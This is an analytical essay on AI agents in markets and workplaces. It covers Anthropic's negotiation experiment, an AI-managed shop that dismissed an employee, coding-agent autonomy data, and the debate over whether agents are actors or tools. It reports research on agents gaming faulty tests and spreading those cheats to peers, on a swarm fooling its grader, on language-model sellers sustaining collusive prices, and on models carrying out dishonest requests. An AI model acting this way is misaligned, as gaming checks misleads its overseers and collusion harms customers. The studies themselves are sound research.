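A better model helped its user mainly when the other side did not have one. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but $2.45 is a better estimate of how much the buyer's model changed the price, because the averages cover different goods. Even $2.45 may be too high, because Anthropic randomised the models but not the deals, and Opus agents may have been better at finding bargains.

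Project Deal shows that changing the agent changes the price, which meets the first condition for being a causal participant. It does not show whether agents bargain better or worse than people, because Anthropic did not run a market in which the employees bargained for themselves. No one lost money by having the weaker model, because Haiku traded only in markets whose deals were not carried out.

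### Would people notice a worse agent?

Anthropic concluded that participants with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. It showed participants their results from all four markets, without saying which model had produced them, and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split compatible with everyone choosing at random.

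That result is also compatible with many people noticing. If 70% of people in this position really preferred the Opus result, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time. The fairness ratings are more persuasive because participants rated individual deals. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. People may not have cared much about two or three dollars on a used item, especially when Anthropic had given them the money. But in an ordinary market they would have even less chance of noticing, since nobody would show them what a different agent could have got.

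How people told their agents to bargain mattered less than which model they had. Some asked their agents to be friendly, and others asked them to negotiate hard. Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the sale price. They also did not make items more likely to sell or purchases cheaper. This would mean that the owner's asking price influenced the outcome, but much of the owner's advice on tactics did not. The result may not generalise, and Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's prompting strategies do affect how well their agents perform.

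### A shop with an AI manager

An AI agent has also run a shop and screened job applicants, whereas Project Deal lasted a week and involved no jobs. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco on 1 April 2026, managed by an agent called Luna. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna advertised jobs online, interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off, and rejected computer science and physics students because they lacked retail experience. It also chose the stock, prices and opening hours. Luna has run on several Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

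*On Running a Real Business*, a post from Andon Market's second week, gives Luna's account of who decides what at the shop. It lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and changes to staff schedules, that no person had approved beforehand. According to the post, Luna consulted "the Board", its name for the people above it, when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. The post is weak evidence because it is a language model's description of its own independence, written in reply to sceptics.

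Mistaken orders are better evidence that the agents make their own decisions, because a person who checked the orders would probably have caught some of them. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna often reordered products that weren't selling. Andon Labs says that Mona, an agent at the café it opened in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). Luna's repeat orders also count against it on the second condition for a causal participant, that its choices respond to their consequences, because a shopkeeper who tracked results would stop buying products that didn't sell.

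The shop has lost money. In the spring, its founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reports that its bank balance fell by $38,814, from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later. Andon Labs signed the lease, and five months' rent comes to $37,500. If Luna's account pays the rent, that expense is about as large as the whole loss, and a better manager might still have struggled to cover it. The size of the loss is therefore weak evidence of how well Luna chose.

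Project Vend, an earlier small shop run by an AI agent at Anthropic's office, improved in its second phase. Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the agent became reliable at finding goods and setting profitable prices. The companies also changed its instructions and gave it new tools, so the better models may explain only part of the improvement.

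Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man it hired, according to Success, a business magazine. Luna had so few employees that the gap could reflect sex, experience or something else in their applications. Andon Labs could test whether sex affected pay by giving the same agent copies of each application with only the name and sex changed, and comparing the offers. Success also reports that Luna rewrote the employee handbook after security footage showed someone looking at a phone during a quiet hour.

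Andon Labs limits how such decisions can affect people. It formally employs everyone who works in the shop and guarantees their pay. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks them. Fortune (2026) quotes a promise from the shop's launch, qualified with the words "For now", that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

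### Who decided on the dismissal?

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee for repeated lateness. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the company called this the first dismissal by an AI boss that it knew of. The dismissal probably happened earlier in the summer, since News Anyway says a July incident came after it. Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time, according to Andon Labs.

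Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* gives the most detailed account. Luna wrote an employee handbook after someone asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to shorter hours or dismissal. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, later cited these rules to justify an employee's dismissal. However, a human manager might well have written much the same rules.

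Luna then lost track of the handbook. One employee came in late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday when working alone. Luna excused each late arrival as it happened, and for months its main effect on this employee was to keep them in work. Under its own policy, Luna could have given a warning after the third late arrival, and the employee would then have either improved or risked losing the job much sooner. Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed them far earlier.

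Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Without that request, Luna would probably have kept excusing the lateness. In the July incident, an employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna, by then running on the newer Claude Fable 5, recorded no issue.

After finding the handbook, Luna recommended a documented verbal warning. It argued that dismissal would be premature because the files showed no earlier formal step, but offered to go further if the staff at Andon Labs saw a reason to. When they told it that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place, Luna recommended dismissal. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* gives the same sequence.

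Changing the recommendation in light of that fact was reasonable. But Luna may also have been guessing what the staff wanted to hear, since they had now come back to the same employee twice. The staff could have tested which explanation was right by mentioning the earlier conversations while making clear that they hoped to keep the employee. A manager applying the handbook would still have recommended dismissal, but one trying to please the staff would have found a reason to keep the employee.

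The reports disagree about whether Luna had issued earlier warnings. Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, writes that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training for months. According to Mint, Luna issued no warnings before the staff stepped in. Luna's comment about the files fits Mint's account better, unless Luna had forgotten its warnings as well as its rules. Stan also names the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which contradicts Andon Labs' own statement.

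People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) explains that a person had to do it because Luna had advised telling the employee in a conversation. Petersson said the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical. If the staff would have accepted a recommendation to give another warning once Luna had heard all the facts, then Luna made the decision, within limits they had set. If they would have dismissed the employee anyway, they had already decided and Luna only supplied the reasons. The staff's two prompts to Luna make it hard to rule out that they had already decided.

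Andon Labs also replayed the scenario on seven frontier models and said that most would have done the same. Changing the model usually did not change the outcome here, although it did change the price in Project Deal. The model still made a decision, just as a human manager would by dismissing someone who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, even though most managers would do the same. If the replay included the handbook and the history of warnings, it suggests that the case was easy once someone had put those facts together. Andon Labs' staff did that, so they probably influenced the result more than the choice of model did.

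Luna was much firmer about problems it could see immediately. When the same employee messaged about leaving the shop mid-shift, Luna told them to stop and come back, checked the front-door camera and recorded a significant performance issue. Luna seems to have had difficulty connecting events over several weeks, which requires an agent to keep notes and know when to consult them. Another worker at the shop told Pirate Wires that Luna was "a damn near non-entity" as a supervisor, and that this was the easiest job he had ever had.

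Andon Labs chose the agent, signed the lease and could have closed the shop at any time, but the agent could still make real decisions, as a manager who works for an owner does. The owner of a restaurant can overrule the chef about the menu, but if she never does, customers eat what the chef chose. Andon Labs did intervene over the dismissal. The reports describe no similar intervention over hiring, and an agent that gave less weight to retail experience might have hired one of the physics students.

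### The division of labour in ordinary use

Experiments like these show what agents can decide when people let them. Anthropic has also studied how much its customers let them decide, mostly using records from Claude Code, its programming agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the person or the agent had made each one. It sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

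These percentages measure each side's share of the decisions, so the overall balance depends on how finely the decisions are counted. Suppose a session contains 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions. At the average rates, the agent makes 3 of the planning decisions and 32 of the execution decisions, or 70% of the total. If the model reading the transcript had split the same execution work into 90 smaller decisions, the agent's share would be 75%. Decisions also differ in importance. Choosing to build a booking system settles more than choosing the names of its files, but one badly chosen command can delete a customer's records.

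People who knew more about a task handed over more of the work. Each instruction from someone the model rated a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. The experts' sessions also succeeded more often. This suggests that people can delegate more of the execution without losing control of the result, since someone who can specify exactly what they want needs to supervise each step less. But Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which it says make up a substantial share of use. People probably make a smaller share of the decisions in those sessions.

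A person can also approve a decision without having much influence on it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take an action, but rejected 39% of the plans it put to them. Review of plans therefore often changes what happens, while review of single actions rarely does. The high approval rate may be reasonable, because most requests concern harmless commands. It still means that a person's presence is poor evidence that the person is deciding. (Why companies give up such review altogether is a separate matter, to do with cost and competition.)

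Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how supervision changes with experience. Newer users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next. They seem to have moved from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. This can work well for code, which is often easy to undo. It works less well for a payment or a signed contract, because the money may be gone before anyone steps in.

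The agent affects how much people decide. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and 35% of the times it stopped were to offer a choice between approaches. So some of the planning decisions people make are ones the agent handed back to them. If an agent were trained to ask less often, people would make fewer of these decisions, even though no one had chosen to delegate more.

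### How much trade do agents handle?

Anthropic's study of autonomy also covers other companies' products that use its models. It sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions an agent takes through software, such as running a search or sending an email. Nearly half concerned software engineering. Sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% (about 8,000) looked irreversible. The data is from late 2025 and early 2026, before Fable 5 and its successors, and covers only Anthropic's models.

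The few percent for finance and e-commerce is a share of agents' actions, not of the economy's trade. If an agent makes 199 searches and then buys a flight, the purchase is only 0.5% of its calls, even though it was the agent's goal. The sample also doesn't show how much money was involved. It included agents trading cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction. The model that did the rating gave these a 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

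Measuring agents' share of trade would require payment records that show which purchases an agent chose, and a rule for whether to attribute a purchase to the agent or the person when the agent proposed it and the person approved it. Attributing every approved purchase to the person would make the agents' share look small. But if people approved purchases as readily as Claude Code's users approve its actions, nearly all the purchases agents proposed would go through unchanged.

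## How do AI agents change what other people and agents do?

AI agents change what rival sellers charge and which rules other agents break, and delegating to a machine can make people less honest. The evidence is strongest for effects on other agents, because researchers can change one agent, rerun the same situation and see how the others respond. This is the test for the third condition of a causal participant. The evidence on people is more mixed, and much of it concerns how they give instructions.

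### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, each earns £100 a day. A station that undercuts the other earns £160 that day, but its rival matches the cut the next morning, and both earn £60 a day from then on. Undercutting therefore gains £60 once and loses £40 on every later day. If a station values a pound tomorrow at δ pounds today, keeping the high price pays when

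60 ≤ 40δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 0.6. The owners never have to speak to each other. Each only has to see the other's price, expect retaliation and care enough about future profit. Economists call this tacit collusion. They measure it against the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more that day by changing its own price alone.

A pricing algorithm can reach the same result by trial and error. Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, estimates the value of each price given the prices both sellers recently charged. If a price cut brings higher profit for one day and lower profit for several days after, the algorithm lowers its estimate of the value of cutting. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, such programs settled on prices above the competitive level. They responded to price cuts with cuts of their own, then gradually raised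 prices again over several rounds.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) relays a less strategic explanation from other economists: the programs explore too little. A program that got poor results the few times it tried low prices may never try them again. Two such programs would keep their prices high without punishing each other for price cuts. Customers pay the same under either explanation, but the remedy differs. Forcing programs to experiment more should lower prices only if too little exploration was keeping them high.

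### The German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market predates language-model sellers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, for which pricing software became easy to buy in 2017. The researchers had no record of which stations had bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software spread.

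A station might buy software because its local market was already changing, which would make a before-and-after comparison misleading. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, a factor that makes a station more likely to adopt the software and is assumed to affect its margin only through that adoption. Headquarters decides for the whole brand, so its decision should have little to do with conditions in any one station's local market.

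Margins rose only at stations that had competitors, by 9% according to the working paper by Assad. Where exactly two stations competed, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and stayed the same if only one did. In the published version, margins in markets with three stations also rose only if all three adopted.

Margins rose only where every rival had adopted the software, which suggests that it changed how stations responded to one another. If it had only judged demand better, it should have helped stations with no rivals too. Head offices may have changed other things when they bought the software, such as their loyalty schemes, but those changes could explain the result only if they raised margins in the same places and nowhere else.

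### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Each agent had instructions, written in everyday language, to seek the highest long-run profit. The instructions didn't suggest collusion or reveal that the rival was a program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

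Agents built on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92. The GPT-5.2 agents charged 1.79 on average, about 22% above the competitive price.

Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Agents told to avoid anything that undermined profit charged more than agents reminded that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues then paired one seller of each kind. The seller told to protect profit charged less than it had against a copy of itself. Only its rival had changed, so this is close to a pure test of the third condition.

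The researchers also tested why prices stayed up. They rewound a run to just before a given round, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations, because a model can write down a reason that had no effect on its choice.

Researchers disagree about how robust such high prices are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied which agents competed. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

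| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on rivals' prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the example of the two stations. A short-sighted seller has less reason to fear retaliation, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot tell when to retaliate. The jump with three sellers is surprising, but it may arise partly because competition among three sellers would have led to a lower price, which makes any given price look higher by comparison. Variety alone may not protect customers, since in the pair of unequal models, the larger model set a high price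 and the smaller one followed it.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where high prices should be hardest to sustain, because the goods are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most conventional learning programs end up charging close to cost there, but those that learn only from their own results need between 100,000 and 10 million rounds. 100,000 rounds would take about 274 years at one price change a day, or 69 days at one a minute.

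Language-model agents could keep prices high even in this market, depending on how the researchers set them up. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and chose a new price each round could keep prices well above cost. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw summaries of their own profits and only occasionally revised a range of prices to draw from. When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one sometimes held a high price while the other learned to price just below it. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss these effects.

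People can undo the effect of pricing algorithms on prices. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let human sellers choose whether to use a pricing algorithm and found only limited evidence that it raised prices. Participants kept overriding the algorithm and undercutting its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) found higher prices in most versions of an experiment in which people picked a rule to price for them. Advice from a language model did not raise prices further. But when the researchers replaced the people with competing language models, reasoning models charged substantially more than the human sellers had, while models without reasoning charged low prices. Human impatience may therefore help keep prices down, and full delegation would remove it.

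### Cheating spreads between agents

Agents also copy one another's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Vaid registered the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

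Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a file of everyone's previous submissions, each labeled with whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission that had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file held only honest work.

Those cheats came from live teammates, so the first cheat and the later ones could both have happened because the problem was easy to cheat on. Vaid ruled this out by planting cheats in otherwise identical files. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% with the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1. The 44% is high because agents in this version were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team that had an empty file and wasn't told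 this.

Agents might copy a planted cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because it shows them how to pass a test they could not otherwise pass. Vaid separated these explanations by changing only the label. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. But copying remained common even though the record showed that the cheat had earned a penalty, which suggests that agents also copied it because it showed them how to pass. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated.

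Honest agents could sometimes stop cheating from spreading if they warned the others early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted.

The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

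Vaid assigned the neighbours and ran every agent on the same model, so the result cannot be explained by agents choosing neighbours like themselves, as people often do with friends. But neighbours also worked on the same problem, and cheating depended heavily on the problem. None of the 3,055 agents on the second problem, which supplied a third of the submissions, cheated. If the 2% includes these agents, the gap between 44% and 2% partly reflects a difference between problems. The effect of warnings in the networks is easier to interpret. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating stood at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

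Models differ widely in how easily others influence them. About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) randomly gave agents in 420 teams a silent, honest or cheating teammate. Across seven models, 62.9% of agents cheated with a silent teammate, 55.7% with an honest one and 66.2% with a cheating one. This effect is far smaller than Vaid's, but four of the seven models had almost no room to change, because two Claude models never cheated and two others nearly always did. Among the other three, DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time with an honest teammate and 98% with a cheating one.

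Similar things have happened outside such controlled tests. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study of a research swarm whose agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and the swarm used it to get the remaining 34 problems marked as solved in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents protested or raised the alarm but had no enforcement tools.

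The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about a case in which agents seem to have picked up exploits from a message board, because the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's planted cheats are valuable because nobody can tell from an incident like this how many agents learned to cheat from the others.

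### Do people cheat more when they delegate?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers assigned 597 people at random to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them, with one of three ways of instructing it. The share who were honest was about:

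- 95% when people reported the rolls themselves
- 75% when they wrote a rule saying what to report for each number
- 50% when they chose a set of example reports to train the machine on
- 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit"

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people finding it morally harder to cheat when they have to spell out the lie. Writing "if I roll a 2, report a 6" makes them do that, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets them benefit from the lie without stating it. The 15% is partly due to a strict definition, which counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead.

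Vague instructions may explain much of this, and people can give those to a human assistant too. In a die-roll task, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. AI agents mostly take instructions in ordinary language, so the dial may exaggerate how much they tempt their users to cheat. But some of those instructions, such as "get me as much money back as you can", are closer to the dial than to the written rule.

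A fully dishonest request was more than twice as likely to be carried out if it went to GPT-4 rather than to a human agent. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that human agents carried out 42% of these requests in the die-roll task and GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Many human agents refused even though they could earn a bonus for obeying. The institute also reports some evidence, across the two tasks together, that people had more dishonest intentions when they instructed a machine.

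Köbis and colleagues tested three more models on the die-roll requests, and compliance ranged from 79% for Llama 3.3 to 98% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, but someone would have to write such a ban for every kind of task. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often.

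Other experiments found that people's conduct did not worsen, or even improved. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people were as generous when someone had chosen to hand a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation among people who delegated, in a game where a group suffers a loss unless its members together contribute enough. The same paper cites work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when facing a machine as when facing another person. So an AI agent may change the conduct of both its user and the people who deal with it, and the two effects need separate tests.

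### Markets made of agents

Agents that respond to one another can form a market of their own. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies such markets by origin and permeability. Origin is whether somebody designed the market or it emerged as people adopted agents. Permeability is how easily events inside the market affect the human economy, and vice versa.

Vaid's networks and Project Deal were both designed. Vaid's networks were sealed off from the human economy, since nobody outside depended on the code, while Project Deal was open to it because people handed over real goods. Tomašev and colleagues expect the default to be a market that is also open but that nobody designed. In such a market, they note, AI agents would be taking part in the economy people already have.

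Permeability, or how open an agent market is to the wider economy, matters because problems can spread faster than people can intervene. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden fall in share prices that researchers commonly attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another. In an open agent market, a similar collapse could affect wages or suppliers. One safeguard they discuss is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. But no single firm can decide how open the whole market is. A firm that isolates its own agents loses trade with other firms' agents and gains little protection unless those firms do the same.

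Hadfield and Koh ask how prices change when AI agents shop for people. An agent never knows exactly what its user wants, so it makes mistakes. Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge what their users would pay for a brand's product, typically by £5. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the average error is about 5p (£5 divided by the square root of 10,000). If all the agents run on one model that overestimates what users would pay by £5, the average error stays at £5. The brand can then raise its price, and people who do their own shopping pay more too.

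Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which agents' mistakes of this kind lower market prices by enough to leave consumers better off. They also cite a model by Liang in which agents search for partners on people's behalf. In that model, however, if compatibility depends on enough traits, a person does better by meeting two candidates than by letting an agent that imperfectly copies them search through an unlimited number.

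In bargaining, a negotiator who is less eager to settle tends to get better terms, so each user has a reason to make their agent stubborn. If everyone does this, agents may walk away from deals that would have benefited both sides. People have always been able to hire stubborn negotiators, but with AI agents they can also specify how stubborn the negotiator is.

### From a laboratory market to an economy

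Experiments that compare users of an AI agent with non-users can badly misjudge its effect on a whole economy, because the non-users also adjust to the agent. That adjustment is what makes the agent a participant. Suppose a city gives pricing software to half its shops, chosen at random. Each of these shops gains £10 a day by taking customers from the others, which lose £10 each. The experiment would show an advantage of £20 a day, although the shops as a group gained nothing. If the software instead raised its users' prices and the other shops followed, the two groups might look the same even though every customer paid more.

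Assad and colleagues partly avoided this by comparing whole local markets. Nobody has done the same for sellers that use language models to set prices. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such sellers were too new to have produced public data at scale. Fish and colleagues name Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and cite evidence that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This does not show that AI pricing raised the markups, because the firms that could afford it may have been those already gaining market power.

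Laboratory markets also hold some conditions fixed that would change in a real market. The number of sellers stays constant, whereas high profits normally attract new firms. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, adding a fifth seller removed most of the markup. Fish and colleagues represent buyers with an equation, but real buyers may soon have agents that check every seller in seconds, so a seller that charged more than a rival would lose more sales. Nobody knows whether that would outweigh the sellers' ability to keep prices up.

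*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls for tests under real conditions, including randomised trials that follow people for a long time. A delivery platform could run such a trial on prices by offering pricing agents to every restaurant in some randomly chosen towns and to none in the others, then comparing what customers paid in each town.

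## Are AI agents actors or instruments?

AI agents are both actors and instruments. They are instruments because people use them to serve human goals, and actors because they choose how to serve those goals and can change course when the consequences change. A sheepdog is both in the same way, since the shepherd uses it to move sheep and the dog decides which way to run. The two descriptions conflict only if an actor must also choose its own goals or reflect on itself, and much of the dispute is about whether "agent" implies that.

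### Forethought, intention and self-reflection

The historian Yuval Harari told The Daily Show that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, calls this view erroneous. The essay's argument has three steps:

1. An agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on itself.
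2. Current machines cannot do these things.
3. So AI is a tool, and people should keep it firmly under their control.

The second step is partly a factual claim, and parts of it are no longer true. An agent that spends eight days building an operating system has to do early work that only becomes useful later, which is forethought in the ordinary sense. Language-model agents also regulate their conduct to some extent when they revise a plan partway through. Epoch AI's tests showed that they are worse at judging their own work.

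Intention is harder to check because Margaryan does not define it. If it means pursuing a goal and adjusting behaviour as needed to achieve it, experiments like moving the mouse's cheese can detect it. If it means a conscious state of mind, no test of behaviour can show whether an AI system or the mouse has it.

The third step would not follow even if the first two were true. A toddler reflects little on its own conduct but is not a tool. Margaryan also has a separate reason for the conclusion: talk of machine agency hides people. The essay cites Thomas Fuchs, who argues that when people seem to hand agency to machines, it really passes to whoever designs and controls them. This concern is about the effects of using the word "agency", so it would still apply if machines turned out to have forethought.

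The demand for human control doesn't depend on the first two steps either. Margaryan cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build AI as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency. This advice would have little point if nobody could build such proxies.

### Whose goals are they?

On a narrower version of the instrument view, AI systems pursue goals, but their larger goals come from people. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of software that monitors a person's mental health. When the person's messages are ambiguous, the software overestimates the risk of self-harm and suggests getting help. It can recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance and set itself smaller goals. But its caution makes sense only in light of the larger goal its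 designers chose, which is to get people in distress to seek help. Popa concludes that such a system is more than a simple tool and has a kind of agency, though not moral agency.

*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium in May at which the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that agents, in the philosophical sense, pursue their own ends. He said that AI systems interact with their surroundings and adapt to them, but that people assign their goals.

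At the same event, however, the philosopher Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose biology and upbringing shape what they want. Popa would answer that an animal's goals arise from nature and nurture, whereas designers give an AI system its goals to solve a problem of their own. This difference is real, but it does not determine whether something is an agent. Breeders gave the sheepdog its urge to herd because they wanted sheep moved, but the dog still does the herding. The origin of a goal matters more for deciding who should be held responsible for the result, which is Popa's main concern.

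The premise that the goals are human is also open to question, because people can give an agent a goal that none of them holds. In Vaid's experiments, coding agents were told not to tailor their code to a faulty test, but some of them tailored it anyway. Their tendency to make tests pass presumably came from training, so people produced it, but the person giving the instructions had ruled it out.

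Vaid's agents wrote dishonest code because it would pass the test. A defender of the instrument view could reply that tools often do what nobody wants, as when a car's brakes fail, but brakes fail because they are worn, not because failing would achieve something. The idea of an instrument fits an agent well only when the agent obeys, because its user's goal then explains what it does. Explaining disobedience requires a goal that the user did not have.

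### A tool by choice

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the most influential version of the instrument view. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and makes no claim about what agency is. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Each part needs its own test, because any one could be right without the others.

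Narayanan restated the description in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference. He compares people who work with AI to crane operators, who remain in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. In a conversation with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), he divided software engineering into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and being accountable for it. He said AI is compressing only the time spent writing code. On those proportions, an agent that wrote all the code instantly would still leave about two-thirds of the work to people.

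Anthropic's records of Claude Code support part of this, since people made most of the planning decisions. But they left most of the execution decisions to the agent, whereas a crane operator directs every movement of the load. Someone using a coding agent is more like a client who tells a builder what to build and lets the builder decide how.

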